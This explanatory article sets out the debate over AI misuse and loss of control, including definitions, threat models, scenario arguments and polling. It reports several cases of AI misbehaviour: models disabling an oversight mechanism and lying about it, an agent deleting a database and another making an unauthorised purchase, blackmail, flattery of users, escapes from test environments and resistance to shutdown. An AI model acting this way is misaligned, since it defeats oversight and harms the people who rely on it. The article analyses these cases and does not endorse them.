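# Misuse and loss of control: what people fear from advanced AI, and why it is hard to say

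## What do "misuse" and "loss of control" mean?

Misuse and loss of control are two kinds of danger that people expect from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm on purpose. For example, a criminal might have a chatbot write the program for an extortion scheme. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. An example would be an AI system that copied itself to new computers faster than anyone could delete the copies. Both terms usually refer to general-purpose AI, which learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing software.

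In September 2026 these dangers became the subject of a loud public argument. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts had drawn more than 170 million views by 14 September, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had earlier called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense".

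Reporters wanted to know how it would happen. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* asked, "So what exactly are these researchers afraid of?" Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reported that Coxon told the BBC this was among the hardest questions. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported his more modest answer to CNN about the present, which was that current models pose no risk of extinction and that the worst they can do is perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure. A hacker could use an AI system to do that damage, but an AI system could also do it with no hacker behind it, and then the usual questions about motive and blame have no obvious answer.

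### The basic terms

A threat model describes, step by step, who or what would cause a harm, by what means, and what would stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sketches one for biological weapons. It starts with an AI model whose knowledge of biology is useful for both medical research and making weapons. A malicious person uses the AI model to develop a weapon and releases it, and many people die. Developers can try to prevent this by checking who their customers are, or by using safeguards, which are measures that keep an AI model from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously.

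Chin prefers a different name for such an account because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity and implies a threat actor, someone who means to do harm. Some AI risks involve no such person. The objection is fair, but the term also has a wider use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses it for any attempt to anticipate how people might exploit or misuse an AI system or how the system might otherwise cause harm.

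An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a command line, a text window where programmers type instructions for a computer. A chatbot can describe how to find a cheap flight, while an agent can open the airline's site, fill in the form and pay. Agents matter to both misuse and loss of control because each of those steps used to need a person.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise because developers set a goal that only approximates the one they have in mind. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making them correct more often. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin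 that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead. These examples don't require a system to want things as a person does. Bengio and colleagues define even deception by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming consciousness, and "pursue" can be read the same way.

A system's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. This shows that the models were capable of this behavior, but not their propensity for it, meaning how often they would do it under ordinary instructions.

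The distinction matters because a person who misuses an AI system supplies the harmful purpose, so the main question about the system is what it can do for that person. Researchers try to measure this as uplift, which is how much more someone achieves with AI than with the other tools available, such as a search engine. If no person is trying to cause loss of control, it requires the system itself to have a harmful propensity and an opportunity to act on it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as the chance to set up new computers for itself.

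### Where loss of control sits among the risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud and other crimes that use AI-generated content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Systemic risks come from the wide adoption of AI, and the two they examine are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. They class loss of control as a malfunction, along with everyday failures such as invented facts and faulty code.

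They define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, so classifying loss of control as a malfunction makes sense. The classification can still mislead, because a system that invents a fact is doing its job badly, while the loss-of-control scenarios require a system skilled at concealing its behaviour, carrying out long plans and evading attempts to stop it. Chin treats this difference as a separate dimension of risk, distinguishing models that succeed at something people do not want from models that fail at something people do want.

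Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or ...". The word "anyone's" excludes a case where a spy agency steals a model and runs it. The developer has lost control of the model, but the agency has gained it, and what the agency does with it is misuse. Other definitions are less demanding on this point. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, bases its definition on whether the human operator can still prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes once a system has broken its authorised limits.

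The difficulty of recovery also matters. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* instead uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which could cover a crisis that looks hopeless on the first day and ends within a week. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a scheme for emergency planners that first separates cases where recovery is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". If recovery is possible, responders can contain the system and neutralise the threat. If it is impossible, all the useful work has to be done beforehand, by restricting what an AI system could attack. Gruetzemacher then divides the recoverable cases into accidental ones, which call for automatic circuit-breakers, and adversarial ones, which call for measures that escalate gradually.

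All this concerns what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control. Its most extreme form is takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. In the passive form, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes. A closely related idea is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step, without any attack, as institutions hand decisions and work to AI. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for active loss of control, but their evidence dates from before December 2025, so it does not cover the incidents of 2026.

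The explainer in The Straits Times divides the risks differently, into three scenarios: humans use highly capable AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, AI causes harm while pursuing a goal that a human assigned, or AI develops an objective that conflicts with humans. The first is misuse. The other two are both misalignment, distinguished by where the goal came from, and that distinction is hard to maintain. The example of an AI with a conflicting objective comes from Bengio, who imagines a system that concludes it must not be turned off "in order to achieve the given goal". But a given goal is an assigned one, and the system resists shutdown only as a means to it, so a system could apparently escape control without having a goal of its own.

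### From accidents to misalignment

Chin describes an early and still common version of the distinction, which sorts risks into accidents and misuse according to intent. In a 2019 essay, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added a third category, "structure". Structural risks arise from the way many parts of a system interact. In Chin's example, a minor disruption to a tightly optimised global supply chain sets off feedback loops that end in a general collapse, although no one intends harm and no single part is broken.

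By 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were dividing risks into four groups: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment and mistakes had earlier been grouped together as accidents. A misaligned system pursues something its makers did not intend, whereas a system that makes a mistake gets something wrong while pursuing what they did intend. A spell-checker can only make mistakes, but a system that pursues goals over many steps can also be misaligned, so misalignment needs its own group once such systems exist.

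Chin also separates whether anyone intends the harm from whether humans, AI systems or both bring it about. If a criminal has an AI agent carry out an entire break-in, the harm is still misuse because the criminal intended it.

Misuse is therefore defined by someone's intent, while loss of control is defined by people's inability to end a situation without unacceptable losses. The two can overlap, since a person might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control. A good deal of AI misbehaviour fits neither definition.

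### Degrees of loss of control

Much of that misbehaviour consists of unauthorised actions, which are single acts by an AI system outside what people asked or allowed it to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A coding system deleted an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Operator, an OpenAI agent, made a purchase for a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything.

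Whether these were cases of loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and nobody was reliably directing Operator when it paid. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a list of conditions that begins with a system behaving contrary to its instructions. Stix and colleagues argue that counting cases like these two would risk making the definition overly broad. Without a clear definition, they add, people could cry wolf over events that fall short of loss of control, and that could feed scepticism about the threat itself. They propose three degrees:

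- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are permanent and of the utmost severity, such as human extinction.

The deleted database and the unwanted purchase are deviations. Stix and colleagues illustrate a bounded case with a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux (2025) in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems. Operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

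The boundaries between the degrees come from a review of 130 works. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. They took their lower boundary from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which set the threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data at $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. All 12 scenarios exceeded that threshold. Eight were bounded and four ended in extinction.

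The three degrees are useful, but the numbers are less reliable. Stix and colleagues plot the scenarios by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt, but they use the same estimate of economic damage for both, so the second axis adds no information. Writers on catastrophe are also unlikely to write a scenario about a mistaken purchase. The absence of small events from this literature is good evidence of how these writers use the term, but much weaker evidence of where the danger starts.

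Strict loss of control is also a much narrower category than loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it. Suppose that removing a swarm of AI systems took years and meant scrapping a large share of the world's computers. This would meet Bengio and colleagues' criterion of extreme cost, but Stix and colleagues would call it bounded loss of control because humanity would survive. A single unauthorised action doesn't meet either standard, because people can usually stop the system and repair the damage, whereas in loss of control such actions continue. Some deviations may still be early warnings. Stix and colleagues concede that people can lose control gradually and may struggle to identify the moment when they lost it.

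### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

In engineering, a human in the loop is a person who must approve a machine's actions. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase this way, to describe people reviewing an automated system's actions before it takes them. Operator's training was meant to ensure this kind of review for purchases. In the argument about misuse, the phrase means a person who chooses the harmful goal and whose actions are necessary to reach it.

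To an engineer, the "human in the loop" is a safeguard who approves an AI agent's steps, whereas the human in a case of misuse is the source of the danger. A bank clerk who approves an agent's payments is in the loop in the engineer's sense, though nobody at the bank means any harm. If an extortionist sends an agent into a hospital's network and leaves it to run unattended, an engineer would say there is no human in the loop, because no one approves the agent's steps. Yet the harm still depends on the extortionist, who picked the hospital, started the agent and has to collect the money. The police can arrest that person, who may also have second thoughts.

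### The same power cut under both headings

Suppose that an attack on an electricity company's network cuts the power to a large region. Stix and colleagues mention a scenario of this kind, in which AI causes blackouts that begin in the United States. The break-in could follow the same technical steps whether or not a person wanted it, and the company's engineers might be unable to tell for some time whether anyone did. Even a long blackout is not in itself loss of control, so the right-hand column below describes a case in which the AI systems behind it keep running and nobody can shut them down without unacceptable losses.

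| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the power cut? | A person or group, such as an extortionist or a hostile state | No person; the AI systems cut the power as a means to another goal or as a side effect |
| Who acts? | The attacker, with an AI system that writes the code or, as an agent, carries out most of the break-in | The AI systems, on computers that nobody has managed to take back |
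| Who could stop it? | The attacker, by calling it off; the police; the company's own defenders; the developer, if the model runs on the developer's computers | The company's defenders may restore the power, but stopping the AI systems would take extreme measures, such as shutting down large parts of the network; in the worst case nobody can |

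## Why is the fear of advanced AI hard to put into words?

Soon after he left Anthropic, Coxon wrote on X that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he added, in a post that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. His resignation thread, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, had warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power, but it doesn't describe what the systems would do with those capabilities or why nobody would survive. Hubinger's reply was no more specific. He called the risk from present models low and said he worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expects it to arise from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less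 human help.

People who fear misuse rarely have trouble putting their fear into words. "A gang uses a chatbot to break into a hospital and demands a ransom" is a complete scenario in one sentence. People who fear loss of control have more trouble, and the least flattering explanation is that they have no scenario to give. They offer other explanations for the difficulty, some much better than others.

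### Predicting the winner without the moves

The best-known explanation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they compare a superintelligence with Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. You would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will win. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

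A footnote explains how you can be sure that a stronger chess player will beat you while being unsure of every move. This seems odd because the moves determine the outcome, but the stronger player knows more than you do about where they lead. If that player makes a move that looks like a blunder, you should suspect that you have missed something.

Soares was still making this argument in 2026. In a CNN story carried by Scripps News, he was asked how AI could kill everyone. He said he was worried about an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, not about one that takes humanity's. In Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he describes a competition for resources that humans would lose. He also compares humanity to passengers on a bus heading for a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the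 bus, he says, but sensible people would stop the bus before arguing about the odds.

The chess argument does defeat one objection, which is that a catastrophe can't happen if nobody can say how. But we know from a huge number of games that Stockfish is stronger than us, and the rules of chess make it our opponent. For an AI that nobody has built, we would need evidence both that it would be stronger and that it would oppose us. The argument also doesn't show when a catastrophe would happen. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in *Przestał odkładać na emeryturę ze strachu przed AI*, points out that Soares cannot explain how the catastrophe would come about and still thinks it could happen within a decade.

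Chess also gives both sides equal pieces. An engine that starts without its queen can lose to a much weaker player. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, similarly says in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that some scenarios confuse intelligence with power. An AI that wanted to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters. Soares would presumably answer that a good enough player wins back the missing pieces, since he thinks a superintelligence could start from almost nothing. That may be true, but chess can't show it, because its pieces and rules are fixed. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* offers a bet that the chess program AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. Even if the bet is a good one, AlphaZero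 is superior only at board games.

It can be hard to recognise superior ability even while watching it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, was playing the Go champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, discussed its apparent habit of winning games that had looked evenly matched to human experts. AlphaGo lost the next game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the way it lost had at least partially invalidated what he wrote, and that people might not know for several years what truly superhuman Go looked like. AlphaGo still won the match, as he had expected, though he had judged its style too early.

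This explains why the conversation so often stalls, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue separately that a superintelligence would be both stronger than people and dangerously indifferent to them. Someone who already accepts both claims doesn't need a scenario, and the comparison with the chess program Stockfish gives a doubter no reason to accept them. Walsh calls the result an "annoying catch-22" in which people would have to be superintelligent themselves to know what a superintelligence would do.

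### Every detail makes the story less likely

Someone who does offer a scenario has a different problem, because details that make it sound more plausible can also make it less likely. In their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. In one version about 85% of respondents chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, and an extra condition can never raise a probability. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. People commit it because the added detail fits the picture they already have.

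The same thing happened with forecasts of a crisis. Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and relations then to break off. The forecasters who read about the invasion gave the higher probability, although their scenario was only one of the ways relations could end.

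Now suppose that a speaker thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. (All the numbers here are invented.) The speaker picks one route, such as an engineered virus, which accounts for 5% of the possible catastrophes. The speaker also picks a date, which fits 20% of the cases that follow this route. The probability of the story is then

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster from advanced AI. To illustrate the danger, the speaker tells a story involving a particular virus and date, which has only a 0.1% chance of coming true. If a biologist in the audience proves that the story is impossible, the speaker's estimate of the overall danger should fall only to about 9.9%, but the audience will think the biologist won the argument. If the speaker leaves out the virus and the date, the claim becomes too vague to picture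 or check.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that each detail added to a story about the future makes it more likely to be wrong. They still told one, about an AI called Sable, because some people find the danger more real when they can imagine a particular path to it. They set it close to the present because that was easier to write. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that no reader would accept, just as someone in 1925 would have struggled with a description of social media. They conclude that their story is less realistic because it is more plausible than what will really happen.

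Others have since changed the details. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that regards AI as a major danger, explains in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) that it made a video about the book because its earlier videos had come close to the main argument without stating it. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the video team's changes. The team simplified the plot to fit into 40 minutes and made Sable more like current AI systems, which lack some of the abilities it has in the book. If the details are only illustrations, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, it makes sense that others can change them freely, though a sceptic would answer that the details of fiction can be changed freely too.

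Yudkowsky and Soares think that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one, because if almost every path ends in the same place, the ending is predictable. They are right up to a point, since twenty separate routes to disaster that each have a 0.5% chance add up to a 10% risk. But the number of disasters a writer can invent isn't evidence of how likely disaster is, because a writer could also invent a hundred stories that end well. They invite doubters to write those stories, which in their experience depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The dispute then comes back to the same two questions as the chess argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves that their case rests on the abstract arguments.

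Walsh seems to contradict this. He orders five scenarios roughly from the vaguest to the most precise and argues that the more precise ones are more probable. But the conjunction fallacy concerns a story and the same story with something added, whereas Walsh compares different stories. "AI kills everyone somehow" includes both engineered viruses and nuclear war, so it can't be less likely than either. Walsh's vaguest scenario is narrower, because it covers only methods that people cannot imagine.

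A detailed forecast of misuse is improbable for the same reason. Nobody can predict which hospital a gang will attack next March, but listeners will accept the general claim that gangs will attack hospitals without such details, because it has happened before.

### No culprit and no precedent

A listener can understand an extortionist without knowing anything about computers, because the extortionist wants money and has done this before. In a loss-of-control scenario, nobody wants the harm, and the listener has no earlier case to compare it with.

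Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, consider this a serious obstacle for campaigners. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They cite the self-reference effect, the finding that people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives. They argue that the 1983 film *The Day After* influenced public opinion, even though nuclear war has never happened on a large scale, because its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people could remember the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

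Trippenbach and colleagues name two further obstacles. People avoid reminders of death, and they underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that improves faster and faster feels unrealistic. All three effects come from psychological research on other subjects. It is reasonable to expect them here too, but the researchers don't test whether these effects turn people away from warnings about AI.

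People have no precedent to draw on, so they turn to films. Trippenbach and colleagues mention *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, and worry that such films make an AI takeover seem like something for superhero villains. One expert in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* warned that the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, suggests that human-like descriptions may make speculative AI systems vivid, but calls for more research on whether they do.

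People who warn about AI sometimes make it sound like a villain. When Soares described the point of no return to CNN, he imagined humans asking to turn the AIs off and the AIs replying, like a film villain, "Actually, we decided we want to turn the humans off." In the same interview he said that an AI wouldn't need to be malevolent, only to have a use for more computers and no concern for people. Harm without malice is much harder to turn into a quotation. The usual example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI that turns the Earth into paper clip factories, which is difficult to take seriously.

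Another way to make the danger concrete is to describe people using AI to cause harm. The Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times describes doomsday scenarios. Its section on nuclear war reports that many AI researchers worry less about AI agents that decide to end humanity than about people who use AI against their enemies. In its biological scenario, from the research organisation RAND, humans oversee and carry out the attack. Both scenarios have become stories about misuse, and some experts prefer that focus. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One replied that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations" and not "evil AI". Another said that people wrongly expect a rogue AI when the real danger is slow damage to society. That kind of danger, which includes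 gradual disempowerment, is even harder to describe because it has no villain and no single event.

### Details that people keep to themselves

Some people hold back details because they don't want to give anyone ideas. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom called this an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. For example, a biologist who knows how to make a virus more dangerous has a good reason not to describe the method on television.

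The danger of sharing instructions explains why some technical details are missing from these warnings, but not why the scenarios are missing. It is a better reason for silence about misuse than about loss of control, because instructions are dangerous when someone wants to follow them, and in a loss-of-control scenario no person does. A speaker can also leave out the laboratory method and still explain who would act, why, and what might stop them. The people who warn most loudly have not usually been secretive, either. Soares and others have discussed plagues and robot armies with reporters, and Coxon wrote that scenarios were difficult to convey, not that they were too dangerous to share.

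### Can anyone prove the warning wrong?

Some critics see the lack of detail as a reason to reject the warning. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't become like religious arguments. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she said. The story that Scripps News carried compares the warning with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars within five to seven years. Anyone can check whether his company SpaceX has a vehicle and a lander for the trip, and it does not, but it is much less clear what to check when someone predicts extinction.

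Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science and teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, says that people appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence just when they should explain the mechanism. He thinks this "handwaving" is fine in casual conversation, but that lawmakers need a chain of physical evidence and consequences that they can measure.

Xing is right that most safeguards depend on knowing how the harm would happen. You can't screen orders for dangerous DNA until someone has explained how an attacker would use it. Soares avoids the problem by proposing a measure that doesn't depend on a particular scenario. He told Exame that the United States and China should monitor advanced AI chips as they would the material for nuclear weapons, so that nobody could train a superintelligence. But this policy would be very demanding, and governments will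 want stronger evidence for it than for a rule about DNA orders.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the longest version of Khlaaf's argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares use parables in place of evidence, and that nobody can test a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about the systems that come before them. They also say that the pair explain every new observation after the fact. For example, friendly behaviour doesn't count against the theory, because an AI might only be playing a friendly role. They compare this to reasoning that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

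The cookie comparison is a good one, but Barnett and colleagues' case is not entirely consistent. Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. They say this behaviour fits a theory that AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and flattery are typically human, so the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. If so, evidence can count against the theory, which means it is falsifiable, though it may be badly supported.

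Barnett and colleagues also argued in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing AI systems. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their models broke out of test environments or got into real computer systems without permission, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. By that standard, break-ins by AI agents are now among the plausible risks, but extinction still is not.

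The beliefs behind forecasts about advanced AI are easier to examine than the forecasts themselves. Almost no outcome would disprove Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. A flat prediction that everyone will be dead by 2036 can be proven wrong, but nobody can confirm it in time to act. To examine the underlying beliefs, researchers can measure whether AI systems are speeding up AI research and whether models evade oversight when they have the chance.

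The most important question in this dispute, and the hardest to test, is whether developers can learn to control AI systems before those systems are strong enough to take over. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not in others. They compare this with Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They argue that developers will find and fix problems during that period, as they did with each generation of chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a fix which works on a weak system may fail on one strong enough to defeat humanity, and that there will be no second chance. Soares told Exame that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. If he is right, good behaviour by today's systems is weak evidence about stronger ones, and he can't rely too heavily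 on their bad behaviour either.

In his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Scott Alexander accepts that the danger is vague, but argues that it is hard to choose probabilities that put the chance of the full disaster in the next decade below 5–10%. He has a point, because not knowing how something would happen is no reason to put its probability at zero. But that figure depends on the starting probabilities, and a reader who shares Xing's doubts would choose lower ones.

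Some people who share the fear also want more concrete scenarios, because if engineered viruses are one of the likelier routes, people can start to defend against them now, whatever they think about superintelligence. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project has tried to provide such scenarios in two detailed reports, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, but CNN's reporter wrote that even his most optimistic scenario has machines taking over "at some vague juncture". Most of the loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected from the literature were also too vague for an estimate of the damage.

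### Suspicion of the laboratories

Other critics ask who benefits from the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". He thinks AI laboratories find them tempting because the arguments help recruit a certain type of person. A product that might end the world also sounds powerful, which could please investors.

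Coxon expected this reaction and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. Mint reports that he also told Axios he left after four months, while employees must stay for six to receive their shares, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about the companies, which could benefit from a sincere warning as easily as from a cynical one.

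*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at a broader accusation, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and so distracts from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, it wouldn't necessarily keep anyone from dealing with present harms.

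Nearly everyone who speaks about AI risk has a motive, so motives are a poor guide to whom to believe. Anthropic may gain from sounding dangerous. Jensen Huang, who sees "zero chance" that AI will end humanity, heads Nvidia, which sells the chips. Barnett and colleagues want to automate work, and the Seismic Foundation exists to raise concern. Their interests are a reason to check what they say, and vague warnings attract so much suspicion because they are much harder to check than specific claims.

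### What audiences fear

Americans have become more worried about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports a survey from June 2026 in which 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned (figures from TechSpot, 2026). But the question covers concerns ranging from job losses to extinction, so it can't show whether people fear misuse more than loss of control.

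Other polls have covered the two dangers separately. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control, in surveys that include a 2023 British government poll and Seismic's own 2025 survey of five countries. They also cite a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77% of Americans worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, which is a form of misuse. These polls used different questions in different countries, so they can't show which danger worries people more. They do show that many people say they are worried about loss of control, even if they can't describe it.

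Experts spread their concern widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose, from 24 types of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Centralisation of power followed with 23.5%, and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Two of these three are largely misuse, and the short period probably raised their ranking, since many people who fear a takeover expect it after 2030.

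Being worried is also different from being willing to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Having to choose kept people from rating everything as important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

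That fits the idea that people respond to harms they can picture. But with only three messages per theme, the wording of each one strongly affects the average. Without one badly received message about an AI therapist, mental health would have scored about zero, which is neutral. Better messages might have raised the score for existential risk too. The test also took place almost a year before Coxon's thread. The thread's enormous audience shows that a warning about extinction can attract attention, but not that it can persuade people to sign a petition.

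Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and that public pressure over these will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. This may work politically, but it doesn't solve Coxon's problem, because worrying about a child's attachment to a chatbot doesn't teach a parent how people could lose control of AI.

Critics of extinction warnings have the opposite worry, that such warnings work too well and crowd out everything else. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disagrees with that editorial and with critics who dismiss the danger as purely hypothetical. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments testing whether the warnings distract people.

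The three studies included 10,800 people recruited through an online panel between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all sound alike. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

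The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people also rated AI as more capable of causing those, by 0.18 points. In the second study, the headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the larger third study, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

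So the experiments give little support to the idea that a few headlines about extinction make people care less about present harms. They didn't test what years of such headlines would do. People could also rate themselves as very worried about everything at once, whereas the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose. The immediate harms included bias and job losses as well as misuse, so the experiments didn't compare misuse with loss of control.

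Governments and research funders do have to choose between dangers, because money and staff devoted to one are not available for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. To find out how funding and attention are affected, researchers would have to look at budgets and legislation, which a survey of newspaper readers can't measure.

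## What can people do to computer networks with AI?

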